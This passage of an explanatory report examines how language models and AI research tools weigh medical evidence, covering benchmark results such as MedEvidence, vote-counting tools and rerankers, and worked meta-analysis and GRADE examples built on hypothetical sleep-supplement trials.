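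A model may use an answer even when it can tell the answer is wrong. On one set of logic problems, models rejected an invalid answer when asked to check it, then adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. If models treat studies the same way, asking an assistant whether a trial is sound won't necessarily change how much it relies on the trial. But these experiments used proposed answers to mathematical or scientific problems rather than trial reports, so the exact figures may not apply to medical questions.

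The six models also gave up correct answers on the health questions, where reading one incorrect page roughly halved their accuracy. Part of this drop may simply be because the prompt told them to answer from the page.

### Weak studies

MedEvidence is the experiment closest to weighing a body of evidence. For *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. Each question asks how an outcome compared between two treatments, and the models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The models received the studies that the reviewers had used, in full where the text was freely available and otherwise as abstracts. For questions based on a meta-analysis, the researchers checked that studies with at least 75% of the weight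 in that analysis gave usable numbers.

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, did best of the 24 models, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly. Models built to reason at length weren't consistently better, and further training on medical text didn't help.

The questions are also hard for people. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians 20 of the questions and the same material as the models. The clinicians spent about ten minutes on each question and averaged 72%. That is higher than any model's score, but with only 20 questions the difference could be due to chance.

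The order of the studies explains little of the models' error. When the researchers shuffled the studies, the accuracy of five models fell by 1 to 5 points, which could be due to chance. The models also weren't answering only from memory, since DeepSeek V3 scored just 32.4% without the studies.

Disagreement between the studies and the review mattered far more. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41.21% of the time when none did. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers decided whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 itself answer the question from that study alone. If a question had only one study, "agreement" meant little more than that DeepSeek V3 had already answered it correctly. Two clinicians who repeated part of this labelling matched the model's labels 74% of the time. The other models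 also did better when more of the studies agreed with the review, and for them the measure is less circular.

A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies reached. One question was about two ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR, either with continuous chest compressions or with pauses for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference in survival. When the reviewers combined the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). A model answered "no difference" because all three trials had reported similar survival, counting their separate conclusions instead of combining their data.

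The models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which means that the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion. The models seldom chose this answer and often confused it with "no difference", which is a conclusion. One review compared daily COVID-19 testing with ten days of isolation for people exposed at school. The only trial found 0.96 times as many symptomatic infections with daily testing (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). The reviewers called the effect uncertain because the interval ranges from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more, and because staff test results were missing for about a fifth of the schools. None of the 24 models gave that answer, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". A school relying on DeepSeek V3's answer could conclude that daily testing works as well as isolation, when the evidence doesn't show whether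 it does.

Another question shows more directly how a model can fail to discount a weak study. The question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in patients who also have a fungal infection. One study found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk. A model answered "higher", but the reviewers thought the effect was uncertain because few patients had the reaction and its diagnosis can be subjective. The people making the diagnosis also knew which treatment each patient had received.

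Some mistakes went the other way. Three trials tested a device that closes a hole in the heart to prevent strokes, and none found a significant benefit in its main analysis. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because one trial had found a benefit in secondary analyses, while the review's answer was "no difference". MedEvidence doesn't clearly separate these two answers. If reviewers wrote that there was "no significant difference", the researchers labelled the answer "no difference", although a trial can fail to find a significant difference simply because it is small.

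Polzak and colleagues also tried prompting the models to weigh the quality of the studies. They told each model to act as the author of a Cochrane review, summarise each study's design and participants, and grade its evidence using a table. The model then answered from these summaries. The models still did worse when the reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The five weakest models improved overall, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

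The prompt may have been a poor test of grading, because it also replaced the articles with summaries, which may have left out important numbers. The table mainly ranked types of study, placing trials above observational studies, for example, so it was little help when all the studies were randomised trials and the reviewers were concerned about missing data or unblinded assessors. Even a correct grade might not have changed the answer, because in Kawada and Kellis's experiments models often used answers they had rejected.

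### Tests of newer models

Companies have since replaced the models that did best on MedEvidence, and nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on the same questions. SciConBench tests new models every month, but it uses other questions from Cochrane reviews and the models have to find the studies themselves. The closest follow-up, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* by Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 203 of the MedEvidence questions.

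The researchers changed only the name of the treatment in each question and its studies, replacing it with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Without the studies, the models often answered that the effect was uncertain, but with the studies they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatment. Even when the models were instructed to be sceptical, each one's rate of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 points higher than for the real treatments.

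The models sometimes flagged the problem in their written reasoning, but they rarely included such doubts in their final answers. One wrote that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article's findings. Another explained away a SIM card as perhaps some kind of flat, absorbable material.

These results are less alarming than they first appear. The questions asked what the given studies showed, so a model could reasonably treat them as reading comprehension. Following the studies also makes sense when the treatment has a made-up name, because it could be a new drug. Mo and colleagues don't claim that a model should always reject such evidence. Still, the models usually didn't question reports that mustard gas had helped patients, as a careful reviewer would.

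*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) found the same weakness when models wrote their own conclusions. The researchers compared each model's conclusions with those of 81 published meta-analyses. Even when given the right studies, the best model scored only 3.17 out of 5. Another AI model did the grading, and its scores correlated closely with those of medical experts (0.81). When the researchers supplied incorrect evidence, every model they tested accepted it and wrote a coherent but false conclusion.

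## Pooling results across studies

The model that got MedEvidence's CPR question wrong had counted how many trials reached each conclusion. A meta-analysis instead combines the trials' numerical results. An assistant can do this with a few lines of code once it has an effect size and a standard error from each study.

Suppose five hypothetical trials compare a sleep supplement with a placebo. The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means people slept better on the supplement. Trial A is the first search result.

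| Trial | Participants (about) | Effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 33 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 1.49 |
| B | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| C | 280 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.19 to 0.29 |
| D | 64 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.79 |
| E | 625 | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.18 to 0.14 |

An assistant that cites the first relevant study would report a large, statistically significant improvement in sleep, and the citation would be accurate.

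### Weighting trials by precision

The simple average of the five effects is 0.25, but it gives the 33 people in trial A as much influence as the 625 in trial E. Inverse-variance pooling instead weights each trial by its precision:

w = 1 / SE²

pooled effect = sum of (w × effect) / sum of w

standard error of the pooled effect = 1 / √(sum of w)

Trial A's weight is 1 / 0.35², or about 8, and trial E's is 1 / 0.08², or about 156. So E counts about 19 times as much as A, which matches the ratio of their participant numbers. The five weights add up to 349.9 and the weighted effects to 21.7, which gives a pooled effect of 0.06, with a standard error of 0.053 and a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.17. No other set of weights would give a smaller standard error. The simple average, for example, has a standard error of 0.093.

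This is the fixed-effect estimate. It assumes that all five trials measured the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance, which is often hard to believe. The trials may have used different doses, for example, or recruited people with different sleep problems.

### Allowing for real differences

The usual test of that assumption is a statistic called Q, which adds up how far each trial lies from the pooled effect:

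Q = sum of w × (effect − pooled effect)²

If the trials differed only by chance, Q would average 4, the number of trials minus one. It is 6.56, and trial A contributes 4.4 of that. Chance would produce a value at least this high about 16% of the time, so the trials may or may not really differ. With only five trials, the test can easily miss real differences.

The DerSimonian-Laird method, named after two statisticians, allows for such differences. It assumes that each trial has its own true effect, and it estimates the variance of those true effects, τ², from the excess in Q. With k trials:

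τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (sum of w − (sum of w²) / (sum of w))

If the result is negative, τ² is set to zero. Here it is 2.56 / 236.8, or about 0.011. The square root, 0.10, is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects. Each trial then gets a new weight:

w* = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Adding the same amount to every variance makes the weights more equal. Trial E's share of the weight falls from 45% to 35%, and trial A's rises from 2% to 4%. The pooled effect with these weights, called the random-effects estimate, is 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. It estimates the average of the true effects, and trial A's result is more than eight times as large.

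Heterogeneity, the variation between results beyond what chance would produce, is often reported as a percentage:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

In the example this is 2.56 / 6.56, or 39%. The *Cochrane Handbook* suggests that values up to 40% might not be important, but it warns against strict thresholds. With five trials I² is also very uncertain, and a standard formula gives an interval from 0% to 77%. I² also doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are. If each trial had ten times as many participants and found the same effect as before, I² would rise to about 94%, because chance would explain much less of the spread. To tell readers how much the effect varies, an assistant should use τ, which is in the same units as the effect.

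DerSimonian-Laird intervals tend to be too narrow with few trials, because the method treats τ² as known. The Hartung-Knapp correction uses the observed scatter of the trials and a multiplier larger than 1.96, which widens the interval to −0.15 to 0.34. By any of these methods, the five trials don't show that the supplement works, and they make an average effect as large as trial A's very unlikely.

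### Counting votes

A simpler way to combine studies is to count how many are for and how many against. In the example, four of the five trials estimate a positive effect, so counting by direction gives four to one for the supplement. But only trial A's result is statistically significant, so counting significant results gives four to one against it.

Counting how many studies are significant is worse than pooling their results, because counting can get less accurate as evidence accumulates. Suppose a treatment works, but each trial is so small that it has only a 30% chance of reaching significance. The chance that most trials are significant is 16% with five trials and 2% with twenty. Pooling twenty trials instead of five would halve the standard error of the estimate.

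Counting how many studies found an effect in each direction is more defensible. The *Cochrane Handbook* accepts this method as a fallback when studies don't report usable effect sizes. But if the supplement did nothing, there would still be a 19% chance that at least four of five trials favored it, and the count can't show whether a benefit is large enough to matter.

Some AI tools count votes anyway. The best known is Consensus, the research search tool that did badly on retracted papers. Its Consensus Meter labels papers "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no" and shows the share of each. The meter is still in use. *Consensus Tips 1* (July 2026), a Clarkson University handout, explains that a question such as "Does caffeine improve memory?" produces a meter, a written summary and a table of papers.

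In *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes how the tool chooses its papers. It takes about 1,500 results from a hybrid search and reranks them by relevance, citation counts, recency and journal reputation. The answer then summarises at most 10, 20 or 50 papers, depending on the mode. The quality signals therefore affect which papers are included, but the meter counts each included paper equally. A trial with 50 people counts as much as one with 5,000, and a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Tay also objects that "possibly" and "mixed" are the tool's own judgements, not results the papers reported.

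The meter can still help a reader who looks at the details. Tay's *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (2025) gives the example of whether learning chess improves children's academic performance. The meter classed seven papers as "yes", two as "possibly", four as "mixed" and four as "no". None of the "yes" papers was a randomised trial, a systematic review or a meta-analysis, while the papers with those designs tended to be negative. Tay concludes that the evidence as a whole points to no causal effect, although "yes" was the largest group.

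Other readers may look only at the chart, which can mislead them. In 2025, for the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, Jonathan Jarry asked Consensus whether ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, can treat cancer. According to the text of the answer, the evidence in humans was insufficient, but the chart leaned clearly towards yes. Jarry saw similarly skewed charts on whether craniosacral therapy relieves chronic pain and whether skin absorbs fentanyl quickly. The wording of a question also changed which papers the tool used. Asking about the "benefits" of cupping produced a favourable answer, while asking about the "scientific consensus" on it produced a sceptical answer based on different papers. These were one person's spot checks, mostly in the free mode, so they don't establish how often the chart misleads.

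Newer research systems also count votes. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes one for clinicians that sorts claims from papers into supporting, opposing and neutral. Its consensus score is the larger of the supporting and opposing counts, divided by the total number of claims. A claim of "no effect" counts as opposing. If each of the five invented trials contributed one claim, the score would be 0.8 in favour of the supplement when claims were labelled by the direction of the result, but 0.8 against it when they were labelled by statistical significance. The system also shows clinicians the strongest individual claims.

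### META-RAG

An assistant could instead use the statistics of meta-analysis to decide which documents the model reads. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reranker that does this in three stages. It starts with 15 articles per question, retrieved from more than four million on PubMed.

The first stage scores each article's reliability. An article gets one to seven points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then answers three questions about the article's methods, on topics such as randomisation, missing data and blinding.

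The second stage identifies articles that disagree with the rest. Sun and colleagues turned each answer option in multiple-choice medical exam questions into a claim. A model labels each article as supporting the claim (1), opposing it (0) or irrelevant. The program puts these ones and zeros into the DerSimonian-Laird formulas as if they were effect sizes, then recalculates τ² without each article in turn. If leaving out an article lowers τ² by more than a set fraction, the program discards that article unless its reliability score is above a threshold.

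In the third stage, a model compares the patient in the question with the participants, treatments and outcomes in each remaining article. Each article's final score is this match score multiplied by the square of its reliability score, and the one to four highest-scoring articles go to the answering model.

The largest gain was 11.4 percentage points, for the small open model Llama-3-8B. It answered 44.0% of 300 questions correctly with META-RAG, compared with 32.6% when it got retrieved articles in shuffled order. But it scored 38.7% with no articles, so much of the gain came from reversing the drop in accuracy that the shuffled articles caused. The remaining 5.3 points could be due to chance in a sample of 300.

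A larger test used 5,000 questions and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For every method that supplied articles, these are the best scores from four tries, with one to four articles:

| Parameters | No articles | Shuffled articles | Articles ranked by the model itself | META-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 24.6% | 23.8% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.1% | 28.8% | 28.5% | 30.8% |
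| 7 billion | 50.6% | 47.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 14 billion | 58.4% | 56.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 62.1% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 64.3% |

META-RAG beat the other two ways of choosing articles by 1 to 5 points at every model size. Compared with using no articles, it raised the scores of the two largest models by 2 to 3 points, made little difference for two of the others, and lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 4 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that this smaller model may have memorised some of the questions. They also note that GPT-4o-mini scored over 90% without articles, so stronger models may gain nothing from the method on these exams.

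The researchers also removed one stage at a time. Llama's score fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without the reliability stage, 38.7% without the stage that looks for disagreement between studies, and 34.7% without the stage that matches articles to the patient. Matching articles to the patient seemed to help most, but with 300 questions the order is uncertain.

The second stage has a weakness that follows from its formulas. Because most articles don't report a standard error, Sun and colleagues give every article the same variance, v. All the weights are then equal. If k articles take a stance and a share p of them support the claim, the pooled estimate is simply p. Adding τ² to every variance leaves the weights equal, so the random-effects estimate is p as well. The formula for τ² reduces to:

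τ² = p × (1 − p) × k / (k − 1) − v

This depends only on how the votes split, so META-RAG's version of a meta-analysis is a vote count.

Suppose a model labels the five invented trials by direction, so that A to D support the supplement and E opposes it, and v is 0.1. Then p is 0.8 and τ² is 0.1. Removing trial E lowers τ² to zero, because the remaining trials all agree, while removing any other trial raises it to 0.15. Trial E is therefore the only one the filter can discard, although it is the largest and has 45% of the weight in the fixed-effect analysis. The filter would keep trial A however unreliable it was, because it checks the reliability only of articles that increase the disagreement.

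The same is true for any number of articles. With equal variances, leaving out an article that agrees with the majority never lowers τ², so the filter can remove only dissenting articles. On a question with several options, the program keeps an article that passes the filter for any one of them. On a yes-or-no question, an article that fails the filter for "yes" also fails it for "no", because the articles that support "yes" are the ones that oppose "no".

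Discarding articles that contradict the majority may do little harm on exam questions, where such articles are often about something else. It is more dangerous after a medical reversal, when older studies still outnumber the new trials. A large trial like COURAGE might be kept because of its reliability score, but a sound study whose abstract describes its methods poorly might be discarded.

The assistant can fix this by using real effect sizes and standard errors. When a paper gives no standard error, the assistant can often calculate it from the confidence interval, as with the 17-minute estimate for magnesium. But it has to read the numbers correctly. A common mistake is to take a group's standard error for its standard deviation. In trial B, with 200 people per group, the standard error is 14 times smaller than the standard deviation, so this mistake would turn an effect of 0.10 into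 1.4 and raise the fixed-effect estimate from 0.06 to about 0.4.

### What pooling can't repair

Even if every number is copied correctly, a pooled estimate can mislead when the trials were designed to answer different questions. Suppose trials A and D tested the supplement in people with insomnia, and B, C and E tested it in people who slept normally. The fixed-effect estimate is 0.47 for the first group (0.07 to 0.87) and 0.03 for the second (−0.08 to 0.14), so the overall random-effects estimate of 0.09 describes neither group. But five trials can be split in many ways, and some splits will look meaningful by chance. A and D are also the smallest trials, so the difference could be due to publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often.

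Duplicated data can also distort the pooled estimate. If an assistant counts the preprint and the journal article of trial A as two trials, the random-effects estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The formulas assume that every result comes from different people, and the output doesn't show when this assumption is false.

Fabricated trials are worse, because someone who invents a result can also invent a large sample, which gives the result a high weight. If a fake trial with an effect of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.08 were added to the original five, it would have as much weight as trial E and would double the random-effects estimate to 0.19.

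*Ivermectin for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19 Infection* (Bryant, Lawrie and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 trials with 2,438 patients and estimated that ivermectin reduced deaths by 62% (95% confidence interval 27% to 81%). Another meta-analysis, led by Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool, estimated a 56% reduction. Both included an Egyptian preprint that reported a very large benefit. The preprint's server withdrew it in July 2021 after Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, obtained the data and found serious problems. Some patients had apparently died before the study's stated start date, and many records looked like copies of one another, so the data couldn't support the result, whether the cause was fraud or error.

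An assistant that carefully pooled the published trials in early July 2021 would have told people that ivermectin probably saved lives. Citing one of the positive trials would have been no better, but the pooled answer would have sounded more authoritative. *Effect of Early Treatment with Ivermectin among Patients with Covid-19* (Reis et al., 2022) later reported a trial in which 1,358 outpatients received ivermectin or a placebo. The risk of a hospital admission or a long emergency visit with ivermectin was 0.90 times the risk with placebo (interval 0.70 to 1.16), so the trial showed no clear benefit.

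### Checks, and when not to pool

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different choices to see whether the conclusion holds. Without trial A, the random-effects estimate for the supplement falls from 0.09 to 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.15), and τ² falls to zero. Without trial E, the estimate rises to 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.36). Every interval includes zero, so the conclusion that the trials show no clear benefit doesn't depend on either trial. An assistant can run all five versions in well under a second.

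Leaving out one trial at a time is not enough if several are unsound. When Bryant and colleagues removed the Egyptian preprint, they still found a significant, though smaller, reduction in deaths. *Ivermectin for COVID-19: Addressing Potential Bias and Medical Fraud* (Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington, 2022) grouped the trials by how trustworthy they seemed, and found that the survival benefit depended on trials that were potentially fraudulent or had a high risk of bias. This kind of analysis requires someone to judge first which trials to doubt, because the formulas for pooling can't identify them.

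Researchers can judge a trial better if they see each participant's data. Lawrence, Meyerowitz-Katz and colleagues (2021), in *The lesson of ivermectin*, argue that meta-analyses based only on published summaries are inherently unreliable and that reviewers should ask for the individual records. Evidence from the journal *Anaesthesia* supports them. Carlisle (2021), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, found false data in 44% of the 153 submitted trials with individual records, but in only 2% of the 373 without them. The journal sometimes asked for records because a trial already looked suspicious, which probably explains some of the gap, but the true rate among trials without records is still likely to be far higher than 2%.

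An AI search assistant can rarely get individual records while a user waits. But it can check whether the data are public, whether two reports describe the same trial, and whether the published numbers are possible. For example, if 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is wrong. Brown and Heathers introduced this check in *The GRIM Test* (2017). It catches typing errors as well as invented data, but a careful forger can pass it.

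Sometimes it is better to pool fewer studies, or none. Cochrane's review of ivermectin, by Popp, Stegemann and colleagues (2021), excluded trials that compared it with other unproven drugs, such as hydroxychloroquine. Only two trials, with 185 people in total, remained for estimating deaths among hospital patients. The estimated risk of death was 0.60 times as high with ivermectin, but the confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 2.51, so the drug could have prevented most deaths or more than doubled them. This result described the evidence more accurately than a firm estimate of a 62% reduction, though it was much less useful to a doctor in 2021.

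Declining to pool can also mislead, because a reader who gets five separate results and no average may just count how many are positive, which is worse than a cautious meta-analysis. An assistant can reduce this risk by listing each trial's effect, interval and number of participants, with the largest trials first. In the sleep example, the reader would then see trials E and B, which had effects near zero, well before trial A, which had 33 participants.

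## Grading the certainty of evidence

The pooled estimate for the five sleep trials was 0.09, but its confidence interval doesn't account for mistakes in how researchers ran the trials. An assistant that reports the estimate should also say how much confidence the estimate deserves. The quickest way to judge this is to rank studies by their design. Most systematic reviewers use a method called GRADE, in which they start from the design and then look for particular weaknesses.

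### Ranking study designs

An evidence hierarchy orders study designs by how well they usually protect against a misleading result. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (2011), a well-known example from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, is a table with five levels and a row for each kind of question. For screening questions, systematic reviews of randomised trials are at level 1 and single randomised trials are at level 2. Prospective cohort studies, which follow people who did and didn't have the test, are at level 3. Level 4 includes case-control studies, which start from people with and without a disease and look back at what they did, and case series, which describe patients without a comparison group. Reasoning from how the disease works is at level 5.

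The Oxford CEBM levels of evidence are a rule of thumb for clinicians and patients who need an answer quickly. Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The 2011 Oxford CEBM Evidence Levels of Evidence (Introductory Document)*, point out that people can use the levels even without a systematic review. A footnote to the table lets users move evidence down a level for reasons such as poor quality or imprecision, or up for a large effect.

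An assistant could apply the ranking to its search results in seconds, since most abstracts name the study design. Mah and Pitre's magnesium review is level 1 by design and the 46-person trial is level 2, so the assistant would prefer the review, which is the better source. But a reader couldn't tell from "level 1" that Mah and Pitre rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low.

### How GRADE works

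Reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate a whole body of evidence rather than single studies. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. *High* means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, according to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*.

The developers of GRADE published a simplified version, Core GRADE, as a seven-part series in the BMJ in 2025. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that two decades of separate papers had left users with out-of-date and poorly organised guidance.

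Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high certainty rating. Evidence from observational studies starts with a low rating, because statistical adjustment may not remove every difference between the groups. Reviewers then consider the five reasons to lower the rating listed in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the invented sleep trials.

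| Reason to lower | What reviewers look for | Sleep trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | Flaws in design or conduct, such as missing data or participants who know which treatment they got | Down one level |
| Imprecision | A confidence interval too wide to settle whether the effect matters | Down one level |
| Inconsistency | Unexplained differences between results | No change |
| Indirectness | People, treatments or outcomes that don't match the question | No change |
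| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable results are missing | No change |

The rating can also go up, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining confounding would have made it look smaller than it is. For example, if doctors gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest, the drug probably works at least as well as the study suggests.

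### Grading the five trials

Reviewers must first decide which conclusion to rate. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the estimate with the smallest difference patients would consider important. Suppose that difference is 0.2 standard deviations for sleep. The estimate of 0.09 is smaller, so reviewers would rate the conclusion that the supplement has little or no effect.

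The rule for imprecision is simple enough to program. Reviewers lower the rating if the confidence interval crosses the threshold for an important benefit or an important harm, and usually lower it by two levels if it crosses both. Here the interval, −0.06 to 0.25, crosses 0.2 but stays well above −0.2, so the rating falls one level, from high to moderate.

In this example, the supplement has a distinctive taste, so people in all five trials could tell whether they were taking it. They rated their own sleep, and their expectations could have affected their answers. That lowers the rating another level, to low. The other three reasons don't apply, because I² was only 39%, the conclusion doesn't depend on trial A, and we assume that the trials match the question and that none are missing. An assistant could report that the supplement may have little or no effect on sleep, with low certainty.

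This result depends on choices that readers seldom see. If the smallest important difference were 0.3, the interval wouldn't cross it, and the certainty would be moderate. Using the fixed-effect interval, −0.04 to 0.17, with the original threshold would also give moderate certainty.

In one example from Guyatt and colleagues, a meta-analysis found that corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with an interval from 6 to 52. The certainty rating falls by one level if the smallest important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, but doesn't change if it is 5.

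Risk of bias matters even more in the sleep example. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers to classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias, and to use only the low-risk studies when they provide substantial evidence and their results differ importantly from those of the high-risk studies. Suppose people could identify the supplement in trial A but not in the other four trials. Reviewers would then drop trial A, leaving an interval from −0.06 to 0.15. That interval crosses neither threshold, so the certainty that the supplement has little or no effect would be high.

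An assistant can also go wrong by grading only the first study it finds. Trial A alone has an estimate of 0.80 and an interval from 0.11 to 1.49, so the assistant would be rating the conclusion that the supplement has an important benefit. After one deduction for imprecision and one for the lack of blinding, the certainty would be low. The opposite conclusion, based on all five trials, received the same rating. "Low certainty" is therefore of little use to a reader unless the assistant has graded the whole body of evidence and says which conclusion it rated.

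### Hierarchies in code

Research systems mostly use something much cruder than GRADE. They give each document a score for its study design and combine that score with others. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, use a hierarchy with nine levels in a reranker for medical questions:

design score = 10 − level

final score = design score × type score × (1 + α × usefulness)

The type score is the probability that the document's type suits the question, such as a description of steps for a question about a procedure. Usefulness measures how much the document helps a small model predict a reference answer, and α sets its weight.

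SCEPTER, the clinical system in *Too much evidence, too little time*, instead multiplies a weight for the study's design by a rating of its methods. A language model reads the paper's abstract and assigns this rating, from 0 to 1.

| Design | Med-R² design score | SCEPTER weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-analysis | 9 | 1.00 |
| Systematic review | 9 | 0.95 |
| Randomised trial | 8 | 0.90 |
| Case report | 2 | 0.35 |
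| Expert opinion | 1 | 0.25 |

SCEPTER also gives 0.70 to cohort studies, 0.60 to case-control studies and 0.55 to cross-sectional studies, which observe people at a single time. A paper whose design the model can't identify gets 0.60, so a cross-sectional study can rate higher if its design is unclear.

If the model rates the methods of a poor meta-analysis at 0.5 and those of a strong trial at 0.9, the multiplier gives them scores of 0.50 and 0.81, and the trial rightly comes first. In general, the trial ranks higher if its rating is more than about 11% above that of the meta-analysis. The ranking between these two designs therefore depends almost entirely on the model's ratings rather than on the weights.

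That rating comes from the abstract, where serious flaws often don't appear. For example, readers could not have learned from the abstract of Bryant and colleagues' ivermectin meta-analysis that the data behind one trial were unsound. If a model rated the methods of both that meta-analysis and the later outpatient trial of ivermectin at 0.9, the meta-analysis would score 0.90 and the trial 0.81. GRADE avoids this particular mistake because it doesn't rate evidence higher for being pooled. A meta-analysis of trials starts at high certainty, like any other evidence from trials, and loses levels if the trials are poor.

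SCEPTER also labels a recommendation "strong" if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it. If the system judged support by the direction of each result, trials A and D, which had fewer than 100 people between them, would be enough for a strong recommendation of the sleep supplement.

Med-R² has a different weakness. When retrieved documents contradict each other, it removes those with the lower design level. It would therefore remove a new trial that contradicts an older systematic review before the model could read it, which is the wrong outcome after a medical reversal. The usefulness score may add to the problem, because the reference answer comes from another language model. A document that contradicts this answer will usually not help to predict it, and so will score zero.

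Lu and colleagues found that adding their reranker to a basic retrieval system raised average accuracy on five sets of medical exam questions by 8.0 percentage points for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and by 1.0 to 4.5 points for three larger ones. But they added all three parts of the score at once, so the gain can't be credited to the hierarchy.

Hand-set weights are hard to defend, as Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, argue about both Med-R² and META-RAG. Their own system, for sports rehabilitation, learns the weights from example questions:

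score = a × relevance + bonus for the document's grade

The program adjusts *a* and the bonuses so that passages supporting the reference answers rank above others. With little data, the bonuses stay close to zero. Because the program adds the bonus instead of multiplying by it, a better design decides the order only when two passages are about equally relevant.

However, Zhang and colleagues fixed the order of the grades by hand, and a language model judged which passages supported each answer. The bonuses therefore reflect which designs tend to support the reference answers rather than whether those designs tend to be right. The order is also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues put guidelines and expert consensus at the top, while Med-R² puts guidelines at the third level and SCEPTER puts expert opinion at the bottom.

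An assistant could instead follow GRADE itself. It could calculate imprecision from the pooled interval and a stated threshold, and measure inconsistency with τ. Risk of bias is harder to automate, because a person or a model has to read how each trial was done.

### Whether models can appraise a study

RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for assessing the risk of bias in randomised trials, breaks the judgement into questions, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating for each of five areas: randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. The overall rating is generally the worst of the five.

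Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten models on a benchmark of 860 trials. For 201 of the trials, the models answered RoB 2's 22 questions and also rated the five areas and the trial as a whole. The researchers checked whether each model's ratings followed from its own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was right 98.88% of the time about which follow-up questions applied. But only 45.13% of its assessments were consistent from beginning to end, and several open-weight models scored close to zero.

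Most of the mismatches between Gemini's ratings and its own answers came from one area. The two matched at least 87% of the time in four areas, but only 58% of the time for departures from the assigned treatment. If errors in the five areas were independent, about 47% of assessments would be consistent in all five, which is almost exactly what Huang and colleagues found. Without the weak area, about 81% would be consistent.

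This kind of failure is easy to fix by having the model answer the small questions and a program apply the rules to work out the ratings. When the researchers did this, accuracy improved by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. The model can still answer the small questions incorrectly.

For the other 659 trials, which used an older version of Cochrane's tool, the researchers compared the sentences models quoted as evidence with those human reviewers had quoted. Even when the quotations matched closely, the models gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases. Between 32% and 48% of all ratings were correct but came with a quotation that didn't match. Huang and colleagues call these blind guesses, which seems too harsh, since a paper may describe its blinding in more than one place. With a much looser standard for a match, the rate of such ratings for Gemini 3 Flash fell from over 46% to 3.1%.

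Guyatt and colleagues note in *Core GRADE 4* that studies have found low agreement among human reviewers who use RoB 2, so a model that disagrees with a published rating is not always wrong.

A simpler approach is to ask a model how strong the evidence for a claim is, without giving it the studies. Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested this in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, using 22 open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models read 3,093 short medical claims and rated the evidence for each as high, moderate, low or very low. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, no better than picking one of the four grades at random, and their grades barely correlated with the true ones. Six models gave no usable grades.

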